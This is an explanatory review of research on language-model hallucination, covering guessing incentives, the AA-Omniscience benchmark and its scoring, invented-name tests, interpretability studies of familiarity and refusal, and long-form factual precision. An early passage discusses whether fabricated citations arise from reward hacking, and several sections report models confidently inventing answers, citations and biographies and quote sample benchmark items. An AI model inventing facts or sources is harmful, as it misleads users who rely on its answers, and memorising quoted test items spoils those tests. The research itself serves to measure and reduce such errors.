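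Developers could try to reduce guessing by changing the training rather than the tests. Santosh Vempala, one of the four researchers, told IBM that pretraining could penalise "I don't know" less than a wrong word, but that this might have other undesirable effects. Kalai and colleagues note that existing post-training methods already reduce some hallucinations, but they claim that developers will be slow to adopt better ones if every improvement in honesty lowers their models' test scores.

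It is plausible that rare facts and accuracy scores lead models to guess, but the evidence from earlier work is indirect. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, points out that this work names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes without separating the two by experiment. He tried to separate them by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models saved at different stages of training. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages to 56.7% after them. Asking for sources also raised fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in the later versions than in the original ones.

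That is a large effect of later training, and missing knowledge alone does not explain it well, because asking for sources does not change what a model has stored. But the effect does not show that rewards caused the rise. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be steepest where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it was not. He accepts that the later versions may just be better at following instructions, including an instruction to supply sources they do not have. He writes that settling the question would require changing the reward during training and measuring the effect on fabrications.

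## AA-Omniscience: a score that subtracts wrong answers

AA-Omniscience deducts a point for every wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues cite the preprint by Kalai and colleagues as a reason for building it. Artificial Analysis released the first version in November 2025, with 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics, and replaced it in October 2026 with a harder version of 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and the hallucination rate alongside the net score, which it originally called the Omniscience Index.

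### Questions from professional sources

The topics fall into six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these domains because they account for 44% of US wages and because people increasingly use language models in them. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (the answer is Faulkner County). Another is which version of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, first accepted an empty list for a particular setting (1.5.0).

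An automated agent based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, then revised or removed faulty ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025, so models with older training data are only slightly disadvantaged.

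Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. As with SimpleQA, the error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often models get ordinary questions wrong. But using several companies' models should spread the disadvantage more evenly across companies than SimpleQA did.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 is a weakness, because its wording may suit other GPT-5 models. People reviewed the questions, but the paper does not estimate how many have wrong reference answers. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries.

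### What the models and the grader are told

The prompt names the topic and instructs the model to give only the answer, without an explanation. It also instructs the model to say so if it does not know or needs more context or tools, because this is better than a wrong answer. It does not mention the one-point penalty. Under that penalty, a model gains on average by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, but a model that interprets the prompt cautiously might decline at 60%. The net score therefore depends partly on how much confidence a model requires before it answers.

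A second language model then labels each response correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Partially correct answers neither add nor subtract a point. The original grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders better than the three other models Jackson and colleagues tried.

The grading instructions are not entirely consistent. When the reference answer is "100 million", they count "100.2 million" as correct because it matches to the last significant figure. But when the reference answer is "28 million dollars", they count "28.1 million" as only partially correct because it gives more detail than required. Graders could reasonably disagree about such answers, so the choice of grader may affect the scores.

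Each model answers the full set once. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times for a sample of models, the standard deviation of the net score was below 0.005. That is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, since a single question out of 6,000 is worth 0.017 points on the published scale from −100 to 100. The standard deviation would then be less than half a point on the published scale.

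### Three models above zero

At launch, only three of 36 models gave more correct answers than wrong ones. The other 33 did no better than a model that declined every question, which would have scored zero. Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.

The table shows four of the models. Each model's share of wrong answers is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions it did not answer correctly. The last two columns are calculated from the rounded figures, except the 4.8.

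| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong share | Net score | Score if an error cost half a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 | 21 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 | 19 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 14 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered far fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 but had a higher net score, because it declined most of the questions it could not answer.

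Jackson and colleagues consider the penalty harsh and suggest that a later version could deduct only half a point for each wrong answer. All four models would then score higher than a model that always declined, and GPT-5 would overtake Haiku. The finding that only three models scored above zero therefore depends on the size of the penalty as well as on the models' performance.

No model led in every domain. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast came 16th overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics, so the overall ranking is not a reliable guide to choosing a model for one profession.

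### New graders and a new question set

According to Jackson and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score as of April 2026, at 33, up from the earlier high of 4.8. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrong.

Scores from different dates are harder to compare because the grader has changed. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists two changes. In the first half of 2026, Gemini 3 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was no longer available. In August, GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 3 Flash.

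Artificial Analysis (2026) said the August change had a small effect on its Intelligence Index, an average of many tests, since most models moved by less than a point. The same update also changed the graders of two other tests and the version of a third. AA-Omniscience made up 12% of the index at the time, so a one-point move in the index could reflect a change of about eight points in both accuracy and the hallucination rate. Scores on the index rose slightly overall, and one model, Muse Spark 1.2, gained 2.7 points. The new grader probably moved AA-Omniscience results too, but we can't tell by how much from the index figures.

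In version 1.1, released in October, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published from the first version, along with questions too easy to separate the leading models. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new set, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

Removing easy questions lowers a model's accuracy and net score even if its responses stay the same. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines 20. If the test then drops 20 of the questions it answered correctly, its accuracy falls from 60% to 50% and its net score from 40 to 25. The hallucination rate has the advantage of staying at 50%, because it is calculated only from questions that the model did not answer correctly.

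Artificial Analysis again published part of the set and kept the rest private. When version 1.1 launched, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 across 86 models, and the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public ones. The public questions are therefore a good guide to a model's overall result. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues chose public questions on which models scored about as well as on the full set. If they did this again, that selection explains some of the agreement.

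The agreement is most useful as a baseline. Developers can now train on the public questions, by accident or on purpose. If a later model does much better on them than on the private ones, it has probably memorised answers. The correlation alone is a poor way to detect this, because one model with an inflated public score would barely change it.

### The leaders in November 2026

In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on version 1.1, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46 (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The top score a year earlier was 4.8, on easier questions, so the best models have clearly improved, but changes of grader make the size of the improvement uncertain.

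With 3,000 questions, a net score near 46 has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the two-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 is too small to rank them with confidence.

The leading Claude entries, unlike the Gemini entries, are labeled "Default Fallback". A fallback is normally a second model that takes over when the first cannot or will not handle a request, for example because a safety filter has blocked it. If that is what the label means here, the scores belong to a combination of models. This is reasonable for a customer who would get the same combination, but it makes the scores weaker evidence of what Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 has stored in its parameters.

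### How the hallucination rate misleads

The net score is accuracy minus the percentage of questions answered wrong. Fable 5.1's published accuracy is 68% and its net score is 46, so it answered 22% of the questions wrong. It failed to answer 32% correctly, which makes its hallucination rate 22/32, or about 69%.

For Gemini 4 Carbon, the net score and the hallucination rate *h* determine the accuracy *a*. Its wrong share is *h*(1 − *a*), so

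net score / 100 = *a* − *h*(1 − *a*), and therefore *a* = (net score / 100 + *h*) / (1 + *h*).

A net score of 54 and a rate of 11% imply that the model answers about 59% of questions correctly and about 5% incorrectly. The table compares both models' results with Claude 4.5 Haiku's from the first version.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Wrong share | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
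| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with fallback) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |

Haiku and Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers equally often, and Fable 5.1 gave more than four times as many correct ones. Yet Fable 5.1 would look far less reliable to someone who read only the hallucination rates. The two models answered different sets of questions, so this is not a fair comparison between them, but the same proportions of right and wrong answers on a single set would give the same hallucination rates.

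This happens because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which were 84% of all questions for Haiku and only 32% for Fable 5.1. The rate can therefore rise when a model learns more facts, even if it makes no new mistakes. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If further training enables it to answer 30 of the declined questions correctly, its rate becomes 10 out of 20, or 50%.

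A weak model's leftover questions also differ in kind from a strong model's. They include many that a stronger model answers easily, and the weak model may have no plausible answer to give, which makes declining straightforward. A strong model's leftovers contain larger proportions of faulty questions and of questions on which it has a plausible but mistaken answer. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong and Fable 5.1 gave the true answer each time, those responses would account for 3 of its 32 leftovers, or about 9 points of its hallucination rate. The same 3% would add less than 4 points to Haiku's.

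A low rate is equally hard to interpret alone. Command A+ has the third-lowest rate, 14%, so it is wrong on at most 14% of all questions. But a model with that rate could have an accuracy of 50% and a net score of 43, or an accuracy of 10% and a net score of −3, in which case it would rarely be useful without a search engine.

Even Argon's 4% is a smaller advantage over Carbon's 11% than it looks. If Argon answered half of the questions correctly, it would be wrong on only 2% of all questions, and its net score of 48 would tie it for second place. Since it is not in the top three, its accuracy must be below about 49%. Carbon therefore gives at least around ten more correct answers per hundred questions, with at most about three more wrong ones.

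The rate is still useful to someone who expects to ask questions beyond a model's knowledge, because it estimates how often the model invents an answer when it lacks the right one. Someone choosing between models also needs the share of wrong answers and the accuracy. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers per hundred questions than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct one does good.

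The choice of measure also affects Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models. Its current Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A model that declined every question would earn 5 of those 15 points. GPT-5, with its launch figures of 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, would earn slightly less.

### Accuracy grows with size, but caution does not

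Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on AA-Omniscience rises clearly with the number of parameters, which agrees with Li's results on obscure facts. They compared only open models. Among these, the large models Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate at launch.

The hallucination rate has no such consistent relation to size. Llama 3.1 405B had a rate of 51% and a higher net score than versions of Kimi K2, which are larger and answered more questions correctly but had higher hallucination rates. This would make sense if storing facts takes parameters, while abstaining depends mainly on training. General ability did not reliably predict the hallucination rate either, since MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but had high rates.

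Some small models, such as Nemotron Nano 9B V2, also had better net scores than models of similar or larger size. Jackson and colleagues take this as a sign that better design or training could make models more reliable without making them larger. That may be right, but a small model can get close to zero by declining most questions, and at launch a score of zero was nearly enough for third place. A small model's good net score may reflect how often it declines more than how well it picks out the questions it can answer. Attempted accuracy would help distinguish the two.

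### Obscure facts without a measure of popularity

AA-Omniscience labels its questions by topic but not by popularity, so it cannot show whether wrong answers fall mainly on obscure facts. Wikipedia page views would be difficult to add as a measure of popularity. Views of the NumPy page hardly indicate how many people know which version first accepted an empty list, and a farm in a 1963 Arkansas case is unlikely to have a page at all. Counts of relevant training documents, like those of Kandpal and colleagues, would suit such facts better, but they require access to the training text.

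## Questions about people and things that do not exist

Questions about invented people, species and products test whether a model declines when it cannot know the answer. No animal is called *Penapis lusitanica*, for example, so a model cannot have learned anything about it, and any confident description is an error. When a model declines a question in AA-Omniscience, by contrast, it may or may not have been able to answer. Researchers need no reference answers for questions about invented things, and they can keep making up new names, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the test.

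A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on invented names, so these results need to be compared with results on real names.

### Invented names and real questions in HalluLens

HalluLens includes two sets of invented names. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names by swapping words between the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and discarded any that appeared in the source database. Another 1,950 names belong to fictional businesses, events and products, such as a printer brand called JetPrintIMIO. Because language models often recognise names they invented themselves, the researchers had two models propose these names and a third combine them, rotated the roles, and removed any name that a web search found.

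Each question asks for a description of something that does not exist, in one of ten wordings. A response that treats the thing as real counts as a false acceptance. For comparison, Bang and colleagues generated 5,000 questions from Wikipedia, 500 at each of ten levels of difficulty, using links between pages as a proxy for popularity. They count every refusal to answer these questions as a false refusal.

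| Model | Invented names accepted | Real questions declined | Wrong when it answered a real question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7% | 57% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 83% | 48% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 37% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 4% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 8% | 81% |

Models that declined more real questions generally accepted fewer invented names. Across all 13 models in the study, the rank correlation between the two rates is −0.82. Llama 3.1 8B rejected 87% of the invented names but also declined 83% of the real questions, so it barely distinguished between them. GPT-4o rejected 58% of the invented names and declined 4% of the real questions. The comparison is rough because the real questions ask for one specific detail, and a model that doesn't know that detail may be right to decline.

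Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3 Sonnet declined the same share of real questions, but Claude accepted five times as many invented names and was wrong twice as often when it answered a real question. General reluctance to answer therefore does not explain all the differences between models. Models also declined more often on harder, more obscure pages, and most got a larger share of their attempts wrong there. For Llama 3.1 405B, that share stayed fairly level, as one would expect if its additional refusals were mostly on questions it could not answer.

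The way names are invented has a large effect on the results. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined species and medicines but 19% of the fictional businesses, events and products. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 60% and 13%. A recombined name follows the usual pattern and contains real words, so a model may recognise part of it. It could correctly describe a genus while wrongly accepting the species. The rates in the table are plain averages of the rates for the two kinds of name, and a different mix would change them.

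### Asking whether a thing exists or what it means

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested whether the wording of the question matters. They invented more than 62,000 terms and names based on real ones. For example, they turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by replacing "nuclear" with a blend of "enteric" and "macromolecule", and they followed a common pattern in the names of historical events to create "Battle for Wagner". They kept a name only if it had no exact match in a collection of web pages, books and academic papers containing over 2.3 trillion tokens.

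Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about each name's existence, meaning, date and place. They gave a meaning 33.4% of the time but wrongly said that the thing existed only 16.2% of the time. Asking what something means presupposes that it exists, and the models often accepted this presupposition even though they tended to reject it when asked directly.

Models differed widely in how often they failed to abstain. Over all the questions, Gemma 3 12B failed 73.3% of the time, Mistral 7B 33.9%, Qwen 2.5 7B 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. Jung and Gonen also tested other models on smaller samples of about 1,000 terms and 1,000 names of events, works and places. The table shows how often five models failed to abstain.

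| Model | Terms: existence | Terms: meaning | Names: existence | Names: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 5% | 9% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 7% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 48% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 5% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

The difference between the two kinds of question was largest for gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model, and absent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on names. Larger models did not reliably do better. In the Qwen 3 family, the share of invented names for which the model supplied a place fell from 33% at 1.7 billion parameters to 16% at 14 billion, then rose to 43% at 32 billion. Neither *PhantomBench* nor HalluLens includes the leading models of late 2026, so the rates they report are a poor guide to current systems.

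Some answers counted as hallucinations are reasonable readings of a phrase. For example, a reader could fairly take the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" to mean a skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole. Jung and Gonen count such an interpretation as abstention if the model presents it as a guess, but as a hallucination if the model states it as a definition. This probably explains part of the gap between questions about meaning and questions about existence.

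A response can abstain and still include something false. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses that had counted as abstentions and found false information about related, real topics in 11 of them.

They also asked about real concepts that appear at least 500 times in the text collection. Most models declined these much less often than the invented ones. But the three models that declined invented concepts most often, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to decline more of the real ones. As in HalluLens, some of their apparent skill at spotting invented concepts may come from a general tendency to decline.

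### A familiar name and a missing fact

Questions about real but little-known people pose a different problem. Some researchers propose that recognising the name suppresses a model's "I don't know" response even though the model lacks the fact in question.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such recognition inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked about real basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata, and classed each as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into many separate features, ideally with one recognisable meaning each. They found one feature that responded to known names of all four types and another that responded to unknown names, including the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

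To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers changed them while the 2-billion-parameter model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model decline almost every question, while removing its influence greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist.

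This is causal evidence that the features can control refusal. It is weaker evidence of how much they normally do so, because the added signal was about twice as strong as the model's usual activity at that point. The effects were also smaller in two larger models. Ferrando and colleagues left out any entity about which the model got exactly one fact right, although a person in that group is close to the case the proposal is meant to explain.

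Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar feature in Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model trained to reason. The feature's AUROC was 0.814, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen pair of known and unknown entities in the right order about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result is correlational, so it does not establish that the feature influences the model's answers.

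*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replied that it could find no record of him. Features that favour refusal seemed to be active by default whenever a user asked something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features linked to familiar names and known answers suppressed the refusal features, and Haiku answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the familiarity features for the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess.

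They then examined an error that Haiku made without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write, but it declined to name one by the less well-known Josh Batson. Some of the familiarity features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to name a paper by him too.

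The Karpathy case supports the proposal most directly, because it starts from a natural error and removes it by changing the supposed cause. But it is a single case, and it concerns a researcher who is famous in his field. It also does not show whether Haiku had never stored the title of any of his papers or had stored one and failed to recall it.

The explanation of the mechanism is also incomplete. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and interventions generally had to be very strong to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from successful cases and report that the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

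### When unfamiliarity does not lead to a refusal

Recognizing a name can suppress a refusal only in a model that would otherwise refuse. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four Polish models that almost never decline to answer. It used 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each of four groups: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Brzezinka measured how concentrated each model's internal activity was before it began to answer.

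Before the answer began, this measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, and famous names from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.96 to 1.00. The models still answered, with only two refusals and one hedged answer among 2,520 responses about athletes. False familiarity is unlikely to explain these errors, since the models hardly ever declined even when a name was invented.

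The models did not always know the facts about famous athletes either. The models with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters gave five correct answers out of five for only 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes, respectively. The grading marked some answers wrong for being cut off, but a more lenient standard still gave only 6, 16, 24 and 33. The concentration of activity also poorly predicted whether an answer about a famous athlete was right. All this evidence is correlational, since Brzezinka measured the activity without changing it.

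A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), did change whether a model declined to answer. Given questions with the same wording, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined 24% of those about famous athletes, 81% about obscure ones and 64% about invented ones. Pushing its internal activity towards the pattern for famous names reduced refusals about obscure and invented athletes to zero, and the model fluently made up biographies. Pushing it the other way made the model decline every question about famous athletes. Random changes of the same size garbled the text instead.

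So a familiarity signal can also control refusal in this newer model. But the experiment does not show that the model normally uses such a signal to decide whether to refuse, because Brzezinka derived the signal from the same athletes used in the test and applied it throughout each answer.

The follow-up also tested how familiarity varies with popularity, using Polish Wikipedia page views as a proxy for popularity. In the largest Bielik model, the two had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the share of correct answers rose from 6% for the least-viewed tenth of entities to 68% for the most-viewed tenth. Still, none of the model's 1,600 answers was a refusal. Its activity carried information about how well known an entity was, but it had apparently not been trained to abstain on that basis.

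Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer one account of how a model can detect a problem with a question and still answer it. They tested ten open models on questions that have no answer, such as those that have no definitive solution or depend on a missing document. Just before the first word of each response, they measured how strongly the model favoured the most likely first word of an answer over that of a refusal. They found that about 5% of the model's components shift this balance. The components that favour abstaining tend to act after those that favour answering, and are often too weak to reverse the balance.

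The evidence for this is partly causal. When the researchers strengthened the components that favour abstaining by up to three times, the share of unanswerable questions that the models tried to answer fell from 30% to 20%. But the share of answerable questions that they declined rose from 32% to 42%, so the models became more cautious without clearly becoming more selective. A small classifier trained on the activity of the same components cut false refusals to 13% and raised the share of correct decisions by 12 percentage points, so the components contained useful information that the models' own decisions did not fully reflect.

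This account differs from the one for Haiku, in which refusal is the default and familiarity suppresses it. Both may be right, since the models, questions and methods differ. However, removing the parts that supposedly favour answering made the models answer more often, which fits the new account poorly. Nguyen and colleagues did not study wrong answers to questions that do have an answer, so their results do not directly test the explanation for errors about little-known people.

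### Odd names and obscure people

The spelling of an invented name may reveal that it is invented. In the follow-up study, a simple classifier given only the letters of a name separated real entities from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.786, even though Brzezinka had matched the names for length. A language model could use the same clues and decline to answer because a name looks odd, even if it cannot detect gaps in its own knowledge. Human readers rated the invented names in *PhantomBench* as plausible as rare real ones, but found the invented events, works and places, such as "Triathlon at the Shooting Championships", less specific.

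The opposite error is also possible, because a name that is missing from a large collection of text may still refer to something real. The collection Jung and Gonen searched ends in 2023, so it would not contain a term coined later.

Jung and Gonen argue that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones, which they define as those with at most 15 matches. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, the share of questions that models declined about invented concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the share they declined about rare concepts, but only 0.322 with the share for common ones. This is good evidence that the rates for invented and rare concepts tend to rise together, but the two rates can still differ. Gemma-4-12B declined questions about obscure athletes more often than questions about invented ones, although with 42 names in each group the difference could be due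 to chance.

Whether a model declines a question can depend more on the type of entity than on whether the entity exists. On the larger set of names in the follow-up, Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of questions about real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% of questions about cities. A test that used only invented people could therefore suggest that the model often declines factual questions in general, when it mainly declines questions about people.

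Web search widens the difference between invented and obscure names. Jung and Gonen suggest that a search for an invented term often finds nothing, which helps a model decline. A search for a rare real term may find some matches, and the model may still hallucinate because it learned little about the term in training. Without search, there is no real person for the model to recognise behind a wholly invented name, so a test made of such names would miss errors like the one Haiku made about Karpathy.

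## From short questions to longer answers

A short factual question asks for one name, date or number, but people often ask a chatbot for an explanation that contains dozens of facts. When Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA in 2024, they said researchers did not yet know whether models that answer short questions correctly also write accurate long responses. *The Chronicles of RIDIC* (Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues, 2026) still described the connection as unclear.

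### The same facts, asked separately and together

The most direct test comes from ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They chose 600 Wikipedia pages, half from the most viewed and half from the least viewed. For each page, OpenAI's o3-mini wrote five short questions and one long query asking for the same five facts. Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters answered both versions.

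For nearly every model, 73–78% of the facts got the same grade, correct or wrong, in the short answer and the long one. If a model got 45% of the short questions and 40% of the long ones right, the grades would match 51% of the time by chance. A short answer is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to whether the model will get the same fact right in a longer response. When the grades differed, the short answer was usually the correct one.

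Ul Islam and colleagues give most weight to another result, that models were wrong both times more often than they were right both times. This must happen whenever short and long accuracy average below 50%, because the share right both times minus the share wrong both times always equals short accuracy plus long accuracy minus 100%. The result is therefore only further evidence of low accuracy, meaning that these small models often lacked the facts.

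In the long responses, accuracy fell from 51% on the first fact requested to 30% on the fifth. The researchers suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall harder. But most models scored only 30–50% on the short questions, so the facts requested first were probably easier than the rest. Accuracy also rose to 57% after four correct facts in a row and fell to 24% after three wrong ones. Errors may lead to further errors, but a run of correct facts is also a sign that the topic is popular. Looking for the same runs in the separate short answers would show how much of the pattern comes from writing a long response.

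The study compares individual facts, so it does not show whether a model that beats another on SimpleQA will also make fewer errors in long responses.

### Scoring a biography claim by claim

A long response has no single reference answer, so FActScore, introduced by Min, Krishna and colleagues in 2023, checks model-written biographies one claim at a time. The biographies cover 183 people, from famous to obscure, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views and how often each person appears in a large text collection. One language model splits each biography into short claims, a search finds relevant Wikipedia passages, and another model checks whether the passages support each claim. The score, called factual precision, is the share of claims that are supported.

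A claim can be true even if the checker's evidence doesn't support it. Braslavski and colleagues give the example of a GPT-5 response saying that Tropical Storm Edouard brought gusty winds, heavy rain and flooding but never reached hurricane strength. With only the storm's own Wikipedia page as evidence, the checker found support for just the winds, one of the four claims, which gave a precision of 25%. Search results also supported the rain and flooding, raising precision to 75%. Only pages that link to the storm's page supported the claim about hurricane strength.

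*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that numbers and dates were especially likely to appear in the false claims in FActScore's data.

Precision doesn't measure what a response leaves out, so a model can raise its score by writing less. Suppose one model makes 30 claims about a person, 21 of them correct, and another makes 10 claims, 9 of them correct. The first has a precision of 70% and the second 90%, but the first gives the reader 12 more correct claims. A refusal contains no claims, so researchers have to decide how to score it. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives full marks to any response with no false claims, so a model that always refused would score 100%.

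Tests that award points for useful content instead favor long responses, which have more chances to meet the grading criteria. To offset this, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lowers scores for long responses on HealthBench, a test of medical advice.

### The names that users mention

Biographies of people with Wikipedia pages cover only part of what users ask about. In *WILDHALLUCINATIONS*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) extracted 7,917 names from one million real chatbot conversations. The names include Nigeria and Hurricane Katrina, but also Jeyam Driving School and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA. For 52% of the names, the web pages the researchers collected did not include a Wikipedia page, so a question set built from Wikipedia would miss them.

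That share is approximate because the researchers kept at most ten search results per name and may have missed Wikipedia pages that ranked lower. They also dropped any name for which they found no usable web page, so the most obscure names are missing here too.

Fifteen models wrote a paragraph about each name, and the researchers checked the claims against the web pages. The models consistently made more errors about names without a Wikipedia page. They also tended to do worse on people than on places. Mistral 7B, for example, had a precision of 59% on people and 85% on geography.

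| Model | Share of names answered | Claims per response | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 27.1 | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 26.7 | 92.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 28.4 | 92.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 21.8 | 88.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88% | 30.3 | 87.0% |
| Sonar Large (Llama 3 70B with web search) | 98% | 40.9 | 85.2% |

Claude 3 Haiku ranked first on precision partly because it declined to describe more than a quarter of the names, and precision covers only the names a model describes. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a strict score, which gives one point if every claim in a response is correct and zero for a refusal or a response with any error. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 led on this score by about six points.

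The strict score favours short responses even more than precision does. If each claim independently has a 93% chance of being correct, a response with 27 claims has a 14% chance of containing no errors, and one with 15 claims has a 34% chance. GPT-3.5 wrote the shortest responses in the study and rarely declined to answer, which helps explain how it beat Claude 3 Opus despite getting a larger share of its claims wrong.

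The test uses names from real conversations but adds its own request for a paragraph. Someone who mentioned Nigeria may have wanted help with an essay or a translation, so the test reflects what people talk about better than what they ask a model to do.

### Rivers, disasters and cars

RiDiC, a 2026 dataset by Braslavski and colleagues, tests whether long responses also get worse as their subjects become more obscure. It covers 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models, divided into three popularity bands by their 2024 page views on English Wikipedia. As in Head-to-Tail, each band accounts for a third of all views, so the top band, which includes the Yangtze and the Honda CR-V, contains few subjects. The River Yare and the Moskvitch 402 are in the bottom band.

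GPT-5 and two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, described each entity in English, and also in Chinese if the entity had a Chinese Wikipedia page. The table gives the factual precision of GPT-5 and Llama, checked against the entity's own Wikipedia page. Qwen's results were close to Llama's.

| Model and language | Popularity | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | High | 74% | 88% | 77% |
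| | Middle | 63% | 85% | 72% |
| | Low | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B, English | High | 58% | 72% | 53% |
| | Middle | 42% | 70% | 48% |
| | Low | 25% | 43% | 32% |
| GPT-5, Chinese | High | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| | Middle | 39% | 47% | 41% |
| | Low | 35% | 39% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B, Chinese | High | 39% | 48% | 33% |
| | Middle | 26% | 41% | 26% |
| | Low | 15% | 27% | 18% |

In English, precision fell from each band to the next for all three models and all three kinds of entity. On obscure rivers, GPT-5 made about 27 claims per response and Llama about 30, but about 14 of GPT-5's claims had support, compared with 7 of Llama's, so GPT-5's advantage does not come from writing less.

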